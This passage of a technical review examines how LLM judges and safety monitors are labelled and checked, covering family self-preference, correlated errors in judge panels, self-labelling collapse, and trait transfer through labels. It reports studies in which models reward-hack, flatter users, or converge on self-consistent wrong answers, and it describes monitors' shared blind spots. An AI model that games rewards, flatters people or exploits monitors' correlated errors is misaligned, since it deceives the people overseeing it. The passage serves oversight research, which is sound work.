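*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) shows that differences in answer quality can easily look like favouritism towards a model family. Judges from four open-weight families compared answers from all four, but no judge saw its own answers. Comparing each judge's support for other models in its family with its support for models outside it suggested a bias of 16 percentage points for Qwen and none for Yi, but Qwen's answers were also the strongest and Yi's the weakest.

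The researchers then held the answers fixed and changed the judge. Every family now received more support from its related judge than from the other three, by 3.4 (Llama) to 8.4 points (Gemma). The effect barely changed when they controlled for human preferences on a subset of the answers, although the two annotators agreed on only two-thirds of the items. It shrank by 61% when they controlled for how predictable each text was to the judge, so familiarity may explain much of the effect.

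*Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) used human ratings of over 5,000 answers to control for quality. GPT and Claude judges gave other models from their own families higher scores than the human ratings justified, but Llama and Mistral judges did not.

A more recent benchmark, described by Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMEAPE*, compares related judges with both human labels and unrelated judges. Annotators compared 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages on five criteria, including truthfulness, safety and overall quality. For each related judge, the researchers calculated how much more it preferred a model's answers than people did, and subtracted the same excess for six control judges from other families. Suppose people choose GPT-4's answer 50% of the time, GPT-5 chooses it 65% of the time and the control judges choose it 57% of the time. GPT-5's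 self-preference is then 15 − 7, or 8 points. The actual results, averaged over the criteria, were:

| Judge | Model that wrote the answers | Self-preference, in points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GPT-4 | +11.0 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-4o mini | +5.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o mini (itself) | +10.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | GPT-4 | −7.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | +7.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude 3 Opus | +6.3 |
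| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.3 70B (itself) | −3.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3 70B | +5.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.3 70B | −1.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3 70B | +6.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B | +5.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3 70B | +5.2 |

In nine of the 12 combinations, the judge favours the related model, but how closely the two are related doesn't predict the size of the preference. GPT-4o mini favoured its own answers and underrated GPT-4's, while Llama 3.3 70B slightly underrated its own. Some differences between rows may come from language, because GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B wrote answers only in English and the other models wrote in the other six languages. Only one person labelled each comparison, and a second reviewed the label, so there is no measure of how much annotators would disagree.

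Self-preference averaged 5.7 points on overall quality and 1.7 on safety. The small safety figure is only weakly reassuring, because annotators saw no difference in safety between the two answers in 94.6% of comparisons.

Subtracting the control judges isolates the effect of relatedness, but it also removes any error that all the judges share. If every judge overrates long answers, none of them shows self-preference, but their labels are still wrong. Shared errors were common in this benchmark. When one of the five best judges disagreed with the human label, another of them also disagreed 69% of the time, compared with 38% across all comparisons. Judges agreed with each other about as often within families as between them.

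### Panels of judges

Developers often combine several judges by majority vote. This can reduce favouritism, because judges from other families can outvote one that favours a model from its own family. Pombal and colleagues found that a panel of five judges from different families reduced self-preference on instruction-following tasks. But majority voting doesn't correct a mistake that most of the judges make.

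The benefit of averaging depends on the correlation between the judges' errors. Suppose that each of k judges' errors has variance v, and that any two judges' errors have correlation ρ. The variance of their average adds up k variances of v and k(k − 1) covariances of ρv, then divides the total by k²:

variance of the average = v × (1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k

With independent judges, it would be v / k. A panel of k correlated judges therefore reduces the variance only as much as this number of independent ones:

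effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

As k grows, the result approaches but never exceeds 1/ρ. Kohli's nine judges had an average correlation of 0.391, so they were worth 2.18 independent votes. Five such judges would be worth about 1.95, and an unlimited number would be worth less than 2.6.

The nine-judge panel was 72.0% accurate, compared with 71.8% for its best single judge. Nine independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. On a second dataset, the panel did worse than its best member (77.7% against 84.2%). When all nine judges agreed, their label was still wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% expected for independent judges. A developer who treats unanimous labels as gold labels would therefore keep many of the shared mistakes.

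Some of these mistakes are debatable, because Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree. But even on the items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were worth only 2.67 votes, and on a separate test of choosing the better answer they were worth 1.99.

More elaborate panels did little better. Keeping only the best judge from each of the seven families lowered the effective number of votes to 1.93, because the best judges failed on the same hard items. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more similar. Weighting votes by each judge's measured accuracy, or by error rates inferred from the pattern of votes, closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting.

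Adding less similar judges increases the effective number of votes but doesn't always increase accuracy, because the formula describes only how errors average out, not how good the votes are. Hossain and colleagues added five small open-weight judges to six leading ones, which raised the effective number from 1.88 to 3.83 on one dataset. The mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for a panel of just GPT, Claude and Grok. On a second dataset, about safety, the mixed panel did better (71.3% against 68.0%).

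### Asking one judge many times

Another simple remedy is to ask one judge the same question several times and take the majority answer. This reduces the effect of random variation between runs. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the majority of three runs agreed with human labels more often than a single run did on average.

Repeated runs show only the judge's usual answer, though, which may be wrong. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that 11 runs were enough, on average, for a 95% chance of matching the majority of 50 runs by the same judge. Taking the majority makes labels more accurate on items the judge usually gets right and less accurate on items it usually gets wrong. If a judge calls a harmful transcript harmless in 70% of runs, for example, the majority is wrong 78% of the time with three runs and 92% of the time with 11.

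*On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (2026) describes the same limit in terms of variance, which falls with more samples, and bias, which remains. Repeated votes by one model are also much more correlated than votes by different models. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), the correlations between repeated votes were 0.944 to 0.972 for single Qwen3 judges, so by the formula above, no number of repetitions would be worth more than 1.06 independent votes. For MiniMax judges, the correlations were 0.664 to 0.706, and the limit is about 1.5.

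### A stronger relative or a weaker stranger

A developer need not always avoid a related labeller. A strong relative may share some of the monitored model's mistakes and still make fewer mistakes overall than a weak, unrelated model. Goel and colleagues provide some support for this. After controlling for accuracy, they found that the link between similarity and a judge's scores was weaker for larger judges in the Llama and Qwen families. In the Llama family, it fell from 0.65 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.35 for Llama 3.3 70B. It did not fall between the two sizes of Gemma.

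The better choice of judge also depends on what the labels are for. Suppose a strong judge from the monitored model's family catches 80% of that model's harmful outputs and 90% of another model's, a weaker unrelated judge catches 70% of both, and neither raises false alarms. The related judge is better for finding the monitored model's harmful outputs. But if both models produce harmful outputs 5% of the time, its labels give rates of 4.0% and 4.5%, which makes the monitored model look safer than the other. The unrelated judge's labels give 3.5% for both, which is too low but correctly shows the two models as equal.

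To choose between the two labellers, a developer would have both label a random sample of the monitored model's recent outputs, in new conversations and with the same instructions. People would supply gold labels without seeing either model's verdict. If the labels are for comparing models, the sample must also include the other model's outputs, which is why Kim and colleagues recommend checking every pairing of judge and model against the truth. If the labels are for training a monitor, the developer should train one monitor on each labeller's output and score both on new gold labels.

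This test would show which labeller is better, but not whether relatedness is the reason. To find that out, researchers would also need a strong unrelated labeller and a weak related one, so that they could vary strength and relatedness separately.

Suppose the sample contains 100 harmful outputs:

| | Stranger catches it | Stranger misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Relative catches it | 65 | 15 |
| Relative misses it | 5 | 15 |

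The related judge has a sensitivity of 80% and the unrelated judge 70%. The related judge caught 15 outputs that the unrelated judge missed, and the unrelated judge caught 5 that the related judge missed. If they were equally good at catching these outputs, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time, so this is fairly good evidence that the related judge is better. The unrelated judge is still useful as a second labeller, because flagging whatever either judge flags would catch 85 of the 100, although it would also include both judges' false alarms.

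## Experiments on training with a model's own labels or a relative's

A labeller's mistakes can spread further when a developer trains a model on its labels and then uses that model to label again. In experiments, these rounds of training and labelling have sometimes removed some of the mistakes and sometimes made them more common.

### A classifier that learns from its own reasoning

Martin and Roger report the most encouraging result for monitors. After five rounds of training on its own labels, their classifier performed almost as well as one trained on true labels. They used Qwen3 models, which can answer immediately or reason first, and in each round they trained the model's immediate answers on labels it had reached by reasoning.

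This can work because the classifier was more accurate when it reasoned first, so its reasoned answers could serve as labels for training its immediate ones. Training the immediate answers also improved the reasoned ones. In a separate test with correct labels, training Qwen3-8B to give immediate verdicts on cyberattack requests raised the AUROC of its reasoned verdicts from 0.84 to 0.94. Each round of self-labelling can therefore start with better labels than the last.

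Part of the improvement was greater consistency. Before training, Qwen3-8B detected an unrequested side task in some runs and missed it in others, but after training on correct labels it detected the task in nearly every run. Consistency helps only with mistakes that the model doesn't always make. Suppose a model that reasons first misses 20 of 100 harmful transcripts in a given run. If it would catch 12 of those in most other runs, training can make it catch them reliably. If it labels the other 8 harmless every time, those labels will be wrong in every round, and it can never catch more than 92.

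The method therefore assumes that reasoning beats an immediate answer and that most of the remaining mistakes are slips. The study's data may have made the second assumption easier to meet, because its synthetic conversations were generated with instructions to avoid grey areas. The classifier also labelled existing datasets, not its own actions, so the result doesn't show how leniency towards its own work would affect the loop. The benefit of reasoning may not extend to other models, since it was small and inconsistent in preliminary tests on GPT-OSS-20B.

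Training can also make a classifier harder to redirect. After learning to flag harmful requests, the models sometimes kept flagging them when the prompt asked something else, such as whether the user was French. If a developer changed the definition of harm and used such a classifier to relabel the data, some new labels might still follow the old definition. Further training on general instructions largely fixed the problem.

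### Learning from a weaker model

A few years earlier, in 2023, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether a strong model could learn from a weaker model's labels without copying all of its mistakes. They fine-tuned GPT-4 on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2, as a stand-in for people supervising a system more capable than themselves. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the performance gap between the weak labeller and a GPT-4 trained on correct labels. This effect, which they called weak-to-strong generalisation, was much weaker for reward models.

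Goel and colleagues later found that such gains were larger when the labeller and student were less alike, probably because a dissimilar labeller knows things that the student doesn't. A model that labels its own data lacks this advantage, except for what it can bring out by reasoning or by trying several times.

### Consistency training

Consistency training methods push a model to agree with itself across repeated attempts, reworded prompts or different answer formats, and they need few or no outside labels. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested their effect on models that already behave badly. They fine-tuned open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to show one of four bad behaviors, applied one of seven consistency methods, and measured the behavior again.

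In five of the methods, the model produces its own training answers:

- Self-confidence: it writes three answers, and the one to which it gives the highest average probability becomes the label.
- Diverse decoding: it generates answers with three different sampling procedures, and a small separate model picks one.
- Multi-view consistency: it answers in three formats, and the researchers keep an answer only if at least one other format agrees with it.
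- Self-refinement: it writes a draft and then an improved version.
- Self-rewarding: it scores its own answer from 0 to 5, and the training text includes the score.

The other two methods use pairs of prompts, one with a misleading cue and one without. Bias-augmented consistency training teaches the model to give the same answer to both, and activation consistency training teaches it to have the same activations on both.

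The table covers all seven methods in its second column and gives mean changes for two of them. The last column is a control, in which the model trained on a single answer of its own to each prompt, with no selection or revision:

| Habit | Runs in which it became less common | Self-refinement, change in points | Activation consistency, change in points | Control, change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
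| Sycophancy (confirming a user's wrong answer) | 43 of 174 | +7.8 | +18.8 | −0.7 |
| Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is graded) | 111 of 175 | −11.6 | −55.2 | −7.1 |
| Broad misbehaviour after narrow fine-tuning | 115 of 160 | −5.3 | −17.2 | −0.8 |
| Relying on a misleading cue in restaurant reviews | 86 of 173 | +0.1 | +9.5 | +1.2 |

Consistency training tended to reduce two of the habits and increase sycophancy. Results often varied between runs by more than the average change. Language models did much of the grading, so some of the measured changes may reflect the graders' errors.

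Africa and Mani suggest that the difference comes from how uniform each behaviour is. Nearly all the sycophantic answers followed the same template of validation and praise, while the reward hacking took many forms. A method that favours agreement would then tend to preserve sycophancy and disrupt reward hacking.

Selecting among answers could have a similar effect. Suppose a model flatters the user in 60% of its answers and is always more confident in those. If it writes three answers and trains on the most confident one, 94% of its training examples will be flattering (1 − 0.4³). If its confidence were unrelated to flattery, the figure would stay at 60%.

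The evidence for this explanation is mixed. In most settings, including those with sycophancy, higher-scoring answers were about as likely to be bad as the rest, so selection should have made little difference. Yet sycophancy rose on average under four of the five answer-generating methods and not in the control, which had no selection. Only one of those four differences from the control was statistically significant, and most of the methods also used more random sampling than the control, so the cause of the increase is unsettled.

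The model's starting point seems to matter a lot. Among the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 models, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in the base version and fell by 0.2 in the instruction-tuned version. An earlier study had found that the two methods based on misleading cues reduce sycophancy. Africa and Mani point out that the models in that study seldom flattered users when the cue was absent, so the training spread answers without flattery. Their own models flattered users even without the cue, and the training spread that flattery.

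They also tested whether it matters who supplies the labels. In the reward-hacking experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, they replaced some of the model's own labels with another model's:

| Share of labels replaced | Change with labels from an 8B Llama | Change with labels from a 70B Llama |
|---|---|---|
| None | −19.5% | −24.9% |
| 25% | −27.8% | −11.7% |
| 50% | −39.0% | −2.4% |

Labels from the smaller model reduced reward hacking further, and labels from the larger one made the training less effective. This is a reason not to assume that a stronger relative is a safer labeller, but the numbers are uncertain. The two figures in the first row differ by 5.4 even though they describe the same condition, which gives a rough idea of the noise. Some reductions are larger than the stated starting rate of 22.78%, so their units are unclear. The paper also gives conflicting descriptions of the 8B labeller.

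### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

In reinforcement learning, a model can label its own data and train on those labels at every step. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, had Qwen2.5-Math-7B attempt each maths problem 32 times and treated its most common answer as correct. Attempts that gave this answer received a reward of 1, and the others received 0. On two of three training sets, the model's best results on new problems were about as good as those from training with the correct answers. On the third, its accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of the accuracy from training with correct answers, and then fell sharply.

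The reward jumped as accuracy fell because the model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. This earns the maximum reward because the model's answers always agree with each other. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a similar case with Qwen2.5-3B. The model worked out the correct answers to problems about a sugar solution and a spinning wheel, then gave "0" as its final answer to both.

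A monitor trained this way could collapse even more easily. If 1% of transcripts are harmful, a monitor that labels every transcript harmless is perfectly self-consistent and 99% accurate.

Models can also collapse onto a different wrong answer for each problem. Suppose a model gives one wrong answer in 40% of its attempts and the right answer in 30%. The wrong answer will usually win the vote, and training on it makes it more common, so it wins the next vote by a larger margin. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the winning answer is wrong much more often on harder problems. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on problems from a 2025 maths competition, where nearly all of its majority answers were wrong. By the end, its attempts at each problem almost always agreed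 and its accuracy was zero, though its accuracy had been low to begin with.

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of rewarding a model for being confident or agreeing with itself. Performance rose and then fell with all of them. The paper explains this by showing that these rewards all make the model's most likely answers even more likely, which helps only if those answers tend to be right.

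Researchers disagree about which models collapse. He and colleagues conclude that the methods differ only in when collapse happens, while *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) reports that models that were confident at the start never collapsed, even in much longer training. In both studies, the risk was lower with smaller training sets. According to He and colleagues, small sets can prevent collapse even when every majority answer is wrong at first. But training on the competition problems, also a small set, still ended in collapse.

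### Random mistakes and shared mistakes

A majority vote can only return an answer that the model already gives, so it is not obvious why training on majority answers helps. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) explain this in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* by looking at whole batches of problems. Each training step adds up the adjustments from many problems and applies the total to the same network. Wilson et al. estimate that a problem's own label accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. One wrong label therefore has little effect, and many do serious damage only if they push the model in the same direction.

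Random mistakes don't. If each reward is wrong with probability e, regardless of the answer, the earlier formula for a measured rate gives:

expected reward = e + (1 − 2e) × correct reward

The training method compares each attempt's reward with the average for the same problem, which cancels the constant e. On average, the update keeps its direction but is multiplied by 1 − 2e, which is the labeller's J when both of its error rates are e. If 30% of rewards are wrong, the average update is 40% of the size it would be with correct rewards.

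To test this, Wilson and colleagues flipped some of the correct rewards for Qwen3-1.7B's answers, first at random and then by a rule that penalised the longest correct answers and rewarded the shortest wrong ones. The table compares the direction of the resulting update with that of the update from the correct rewards. A value of 1 means the directions are the same, 0 means they are unrelated and −1 means they are opposite. Sampling error can push an estimate slightly above 1.

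| Rewards flipped | At random | By the length rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

The same number of wrong labels did not harm the direction in one case and reversed it in the other. A labeller that always marks polite requests for help with fraud as acceptable is closer to the second case, because its mistakes all follow the same pattern.

The majority vote's mistakes behaved like random ones. The vote gave the wrong reward to 7.5% of answers, but its update still pointed in the correct direction (1.00). In a batch for a larger model, Qwen3-4B, the majority answer was wrong on 76 problems, but the update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of those problems. An update based on an ordinary reward model scored 0.98 for direction, so a consistent bias doesn't always change the direction of training much.

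Even so, training on majority-vote labels worked less well than training on correct answers. After 20 steps, it raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on single attempts at new maths problems by 23.7 percentage points, compared with 26.2 for correct answers. When the researchers took the majority answer from 64 attempts, the gains were 2.6 and 9.9 points respectively. Self-labelling had mainly taught the model to give in a single attempt the answer it already gave most often. These runs were short, and the errors from successive steps added up slightly faster than unrelated errors would, so the result is compatible with other studies in which models collapsed later in training.

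### Corrections from outside the loop

The reward can't be used to detect a collapse, because it is highest when the model has stopped solving problems. Shafayat and colleagues suggest checking accuracy on a small set of problems with known correct answers and stopping training when accuracy peaks. This preserves the gains but doesn't correct the labels.

*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) reports that collapse became much less severe when the researchers replaced some of the model's wrong labels with true ones. They selected only problems with wrong labels, which a developer could not identify without already knowing the answers. A developer who relabelled a random sample instead would spend much of the same labelling budget confirming labels that were already right.

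A mechanical check can sometimes replace a person. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* gives more weight in the vote to answers that pass a check with an external tool. He et al. tested rewards that rely on answers being easier to check than to produce, and saw steady improvement without collapse. Mechanical checks are more promising for maths and code than for judgements about harm, where often none is available.

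Comparing answers to different versions of a question can also help. *Co-rewarding* (2025) trained models on both original and rephrased questions, and these models were less prone to collapse than models trained on majority votes alone. But rephrasing won't expose a mistake that a model makes on every version of the question.

A second model helps only if it doesn't share the first model's bias. Africa and Mani also had an independently trained reward model choose among the sycophantic models' answers. Sycophancy fell in only 2 of 20 runs and rose by 1.5 points on average.

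### Traits that pass through labels

Labels can also change a model in ways unrelated to the task. In earlier work on subliminal learning, Cloud and colleagues trained models on number sequences written by another model, and the trained models picked up some of its traits, such as a favourite animal. Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) asked in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* whether a judge could pass on a trait without writing any of the training text.

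A neutral copy of Qwen 2.5 7B wrote five number sequences for each prompt. Another copy, instructed to love a particular animal, acted as the judge. The researchers measured how much this instruction raised the probability that the judge assigned to each sequence. They labelled the sequence with the largest increase "preferred" and the one with the smallest "rejected". They then trained the neutral copy on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes preferred texts more likely and rejected ones less likely. For comparison, they trained another copy with the two labels swapped, and a control copy on pairs labelled using a judge with no favourite animal.

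The researchers then asked each model to name its favourite animal from a list, using many versions of the question. The table shows how often each trained model gave the judge's favourite a higher probability than the control did:

| Judge's favourite | Original labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 80% | 2% |
| Lion | 96% | 4% |
| Panda | 44% | 28% |

The labels clearly passed on the preference for cats and lions, but hardly at all for pandas. On the study's measure of average preference, the gap between models trained on the original labels and those trained on the swapped labels was about 13 points for cats and lions and 1.4 for pandas. Repeating the process didn't always strengthen the effect. After a second round of DPO, the gap for lions shrank from 13.2 to 9.6. When the models instead trained directly on the chosen sequences, the gap grew from 2.3 to 3.7.

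The setup also made the trait easier to transmit than in ordinary labelling. The researchers had access to the judge's internal probabilities and subtracted the neutral judge's scores, which removed most of what the two sets of scores had in common. When the judge only stated which of two sequences it preferred, the effect was weak or absent, and with some judges it was reversed.

In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) trained two students, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B, which wrote lists of invented syllables or numbers. Each student's judge was its own base model, made to prefer one animal by an instruction or by fine-tuning. The reward for each list was the log probability that the judge assigned to it. Kim and Choi compared each student with a twin whose judge preferred a different animal, instead of subtracting a neutral judge's scores.

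They tested 48 combinations of student, type of judge, type of list and pair of animals, and excluded two because too few lists were valid. In 17 of the remaining 46, the student's preference moved towards its judge's animal at a 5% false-discovery rate, so about one of the 17 is probably a false positive. In six of the 17, the students had written only numbers.

The shifts were small. In those 17 combinations, the relative probability of the two animals' names differed between the twins by about 2% to 18%. When the researchers sampled answers in 12 combinations, the students' choices changed in two, but neither change is convincing after correcting for the number of tests.

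When Kim and Choi rewarded both twins with the average of their two judges' scores, the effect disappeared in both combinations they tested, so the difference between the judges must have caused it. That difference came from irrelevant details of the lists. Judges favoured syllables that shared letters with their animal's name, and each animal also slightly biased its judge towards larger or smaller numbers.

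The same method can pass on more harmful traits. Judges that favored harsh or rude answers shifted how the Qwen student described itself, though its implied choices between descriptions moved by at most one percentage point. In two of the six combinations with a clear effect at the end of training, the student moved away from the judge's preference.

### Sharing a base model

Kim and Choi found no clear transfer in any combination when the judge came from the other model family. They also took eight combinations that had worked before, replaced the judge with an 8-billion-parameter model from each family in turn, and again found no clear transfer. These judges still scored the lists differently depending on their favourite animal, but they preferred different lists than the student's base model did. Rewarding the lists they preferred didn't reliably move the student towards the animal. On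 this evidence, a judge from the same family is not enough, and it may need to share the student's base model, though the tests could have missed small effects.

Developers can easily meet this condition by accident, for example by fine-tuning a copy of the monitored model to act as its monitor, using the monitored model's own labels. The labeller and monitor would share a base model, so the labeller could pass a trait to the monitor even if every label were correct, and checking the labels wouldn't reveal it. Neither study trained a monitor, and both used students with at most about 7 billion parameters and judges whose internal probabilities the researchers could read, so it is unclear whether ordinary harmful-or-harmless labels carry enough information for this to happen.

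Kim and Choi's paired design could be adapted to test whether a monitor picks up a labeller's traits from labels on unrelated transcripts. Researchers would make two versions of a labeller that differ in one trait, such as how seriously they take an agent's deletion of files. Both would label the same transcripts, none of which involve deleting files, and each set of labels would train a separate copy of the monitor. If, across many pairs of runs, the monitor trained on the stricter labeller's labels also rated file deletions as more serious, the labels must have carried the trait. Repeating the experiment with monitors built on another company's model would show whether a shared base model is necessary.

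## How the labels of deployed monitors are made and checked

The experiments described so far were designed to isolate one effect. Monitors for real products get their labels in messier ways, often from several sources. Developers' papers show who labelled what, but they rarely give enough information to estimate how much bias a related labeller added.

### Labels that come from the writing instructions

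Anthropic developed its Constitutional Classifiers to block help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) started with a written list of harmful and harmless topics, which they call a constitution. A "helpful-only" model, one not trained to refuse harmful requests, then wrote questions about each topic and both harmful and harmless answers. The label comes from the instruction, so anything the model wrote when asked for a harmful answer is labelled harmful.

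These labels come from the instruction given to the model that writes the text, so a judge's leniency can't affect them. They are wrong when the model doesn't follow the instruction. If it refuses to write a harmful answer, for example, the refusal gets the label "harmful", and the classifier could learn to block refusals. Sharma and colleagues used a prompted model to remove refusals and describe this filtering as crucial.

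The researchers also had a model write harmless questions about dangerous topics, but these were so close to the harmful categories that they added noise to the training data, and a later version left them out. Model-written attacks that didn't really answer the harmful question also made the classifiers worse, although data of this kind generally made up less than 2% of the training set. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then compared each answer with a reference answer, and the researchers kept those that overlapped enough.

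The first classifiers guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and were fine-tuned copies of it. Later ones started from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, which let the researchers compare starting points while keeping the data fixed. Classifiers built on the raw pretrained model did better than those built on the safety-trained version. Sharma and colleagues think this is because safety training gives a model its own criteria for harm. The model might treat all talk of explosives as harmful, for instance, when the constitution covers only chemical weapons. If so, a monitor's judgments of harm can depend on the safety training of the model it was built from, even when the labels stay the same.

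The final test also used a language model, this time to judge whether people had succeeded in extracting harmful answers from the guarded system. It compared each answer with a rubric of key points that a model had compiled from helpful-only answers. The researchers acknowledge that the grader sometimes counted general knowledge as usable instructions, and that long answers could collect points just by being long. After looking at high-scoring answers, they concluded that many were much less useful than their scores suggested. Such errors make the classifiers look worse than they are, but the researchers expect that the grader also missed some harmful answers.

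Measuring false alarms took much less judgement. Sharma and colleagues counted how many ordinary conversations the classifiers blocked, assuming that hardly any of these conversations were harmful. Suppose a classifier blocks 10 of 10,000 conversations, and two of the 10 are harmful. The true false positive rate is then 0.08%, not the measured 0.10%, a tolerable error. A developer can set a threshold this way without any model labels.

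### A probe that learns from a copy of the model it monitors

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) added a linear probe that reads Claude Sonnet 4's activations. Its labels came from a Constitutional Classifier that they had fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4. These soft labels gave a probability of harm instead of a yes or no. The labeller and the monitored model were therefore two versions of the same model, which is about as close to self-labelling as the published pipelines get.

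The researchers also tried the original yes-or-no labels from the synthetic data, and the probe performed about as well. This is mildly reassuring because it suggests that the copy's judgement added little error. But the copy had presumably learned from the same kind of synthetic data, so a mistake in how that data represents harm would affect both sets of labels. The test couldn't rule out such a mistake, because it again used a model with rubrics to grade about 7,000 conversations. The main text doesn't report how often this grader agreed with people.

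Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the probe's errors are more independent of a small classifier's errors than a second text classifier's would be. They found that the probe's scores correlated less with the small classifier's scores than two classifiers' scores did with each other. But less correlated scores don't guarantee more independent errors, because two monitors can rank conversations differently and still miss the same attacks. Better evidence is that the probe and the small classifier together missed fewer attacks than either did alone, though the researchers used the test set to choose the weights for combining them.

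The production version, which guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, flagged 0.05% of queries in a month's trial on live traffic. This rate gives some indication of the inconvenience to users, but it doesn't measure how much harmful content the system missed. The main text doesn't say who labelled the data for this version's probe.

### Experts for the difficult cases

Google DeepMind relied more on people. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Its findings informed the probes that Google now uses in Gemini products. Cybersecurity experts selected and labelled short prompts that were either real attack requests or harmless requests resembling them, such as a question about how a famous breach happened.

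Other labels came from these or from the source of the data. Ordinary user traffic was labeled harmless. To make long attack prompts, the researchers inserted short harmful requests into large amounts of code and kept the harmful label. The multi-turn conversations were synthetic. For one test set, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote attack requests as stories. Rewriting can accidentally make a malicious request harmless, so a model checked that the responses to the stories were harmful. This step is the most circular part of the pipeline, but it affects only one of the nine test sets.

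The probes' thresholds depended on short attacks labelled by experts and on harmless data such as ordinary traffic. If Gemini consistently missed some kinds of attack, that couldn't shift the thresholds.

The expert labels also show how Gemini might have done as the labeller, because Kramár and colleagues tested prompted Gemini models as monitors on the same prompts:

| | Attacks missed | Harmless look-alikes flagged | Youden's J |
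|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 14.1% | 0.77 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.0% | 6.7% | 0.77 |

The two models are equally informative by this measure but err in opposite directions. If Pro had labelled the training data, it would have labelled about one attack in six "harmless". Flash would have missed half as many attacks but mislabelled twice as many innocent questions from people who work in security. These figures come from a single prompt and could change with another.

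Even labels that start with experts can be wrong. Kramár and colleagues suspect that label error explains some of the poor results on prompts they made by applying known evasion techniques to the experts' attack requests. They don't report in the main text how often the experts agreed with each other, so it is hard to say how much of any label error came from the experts.

### Labels from another company's model

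GPT-4o labelled all the data for the high-stakes probe that McKenzie and colleagues trained on Llama's activations. The overall agreement rates given earlier conceal large differences between the test sets. Two of the study's main contributors rated each sampled item:

| Test set | Reviewer agreed with GPT-4o | Reviewers agreed with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Medical reports | 93.2% | 85.0% |
| Mental health posts | 92.3% | 84.6% |
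| Chatbot conversations with harmful requests | 88.6% | 80.0% |
| Conversations involving tools | 87.2% | 79.5% |
| Doctor–patient conversations | 83.8% | 78.4% |
| Harmful prompts from several cultures | 75.0% | 58.3% |
| Overall | 86.7% | 77.6% |

Agreement was lowest on the last test set, where many items require knowledge of a particular culture.

Independent mistakes by the reviewers could explain why they agreed with GPT-4o more than with each other. If each reviewer independently mislabelled 12.8% of items, two reviewers would agree 77.7% of the time, and each would agree with a perfect labeller 87.2% of the time. McKenzie and colleagues found almost exactly these rates, with GPT-4o in place of the perfect labeller. Their results are therefore compatible with GPT-4o making hardly any mistakes, but also with GPT-4o and the reviewers making some of the same ones. A third person could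 have checked the disputed items to find out who was right, though this wouldn't reveal mistakes that everyone made.

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, gave their labeller information that the monitored model didn't have. They wanted probes that detect invented names, dates and citations in long answers from Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral models. Claude 4 Sonnet picked out the names, dates and citations in each answer, searched the web for evidence, and marked each one as supported, not supported or lacking sufficient information. The researchers counted the last two categories as hallucinated. This probably creates a systematic error, because there may be little evidence online for a true but obscure fact. A probe trained on these labels could learn to flag obscure facts.

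The researchers checked the labels in two main ways. First, one person independently searched for evidence on 50 items and agreed with Claude on 84% of them. With a sample this small, that result is compatible with a true rate of about 71% to 92%. Second, the researchers paraphrased Wikipedia passages, inserted 904 factual errors and ran the labelling pipeline on them. The pipeline caught 80.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged items. Inserting errors is an easy way to get gold labels because the researchers know what they changed, but errors that a model invents itself may be easier or harder to spot than inserted ones.

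At these error rates, if a fifth of the items in an answer are invented, the pipeline would mark 29% of the items as hallucinated in the training data, and 44% of those marks would be wrong.

Published figures like these also allow a rough check on whether a probe has copied its labeller. By the AUROC formula given earlier, in which a and b are the shares of positive and negative labels that are wrong, a perfect probe that shares none of the labeller's errors would score:

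highest measured AUROC = 1 − (a + b) / 2

If a real probe scores higher than this, either the labeller makes fewer errors than the check suggested or the probe has learned some of the labeller's errors.

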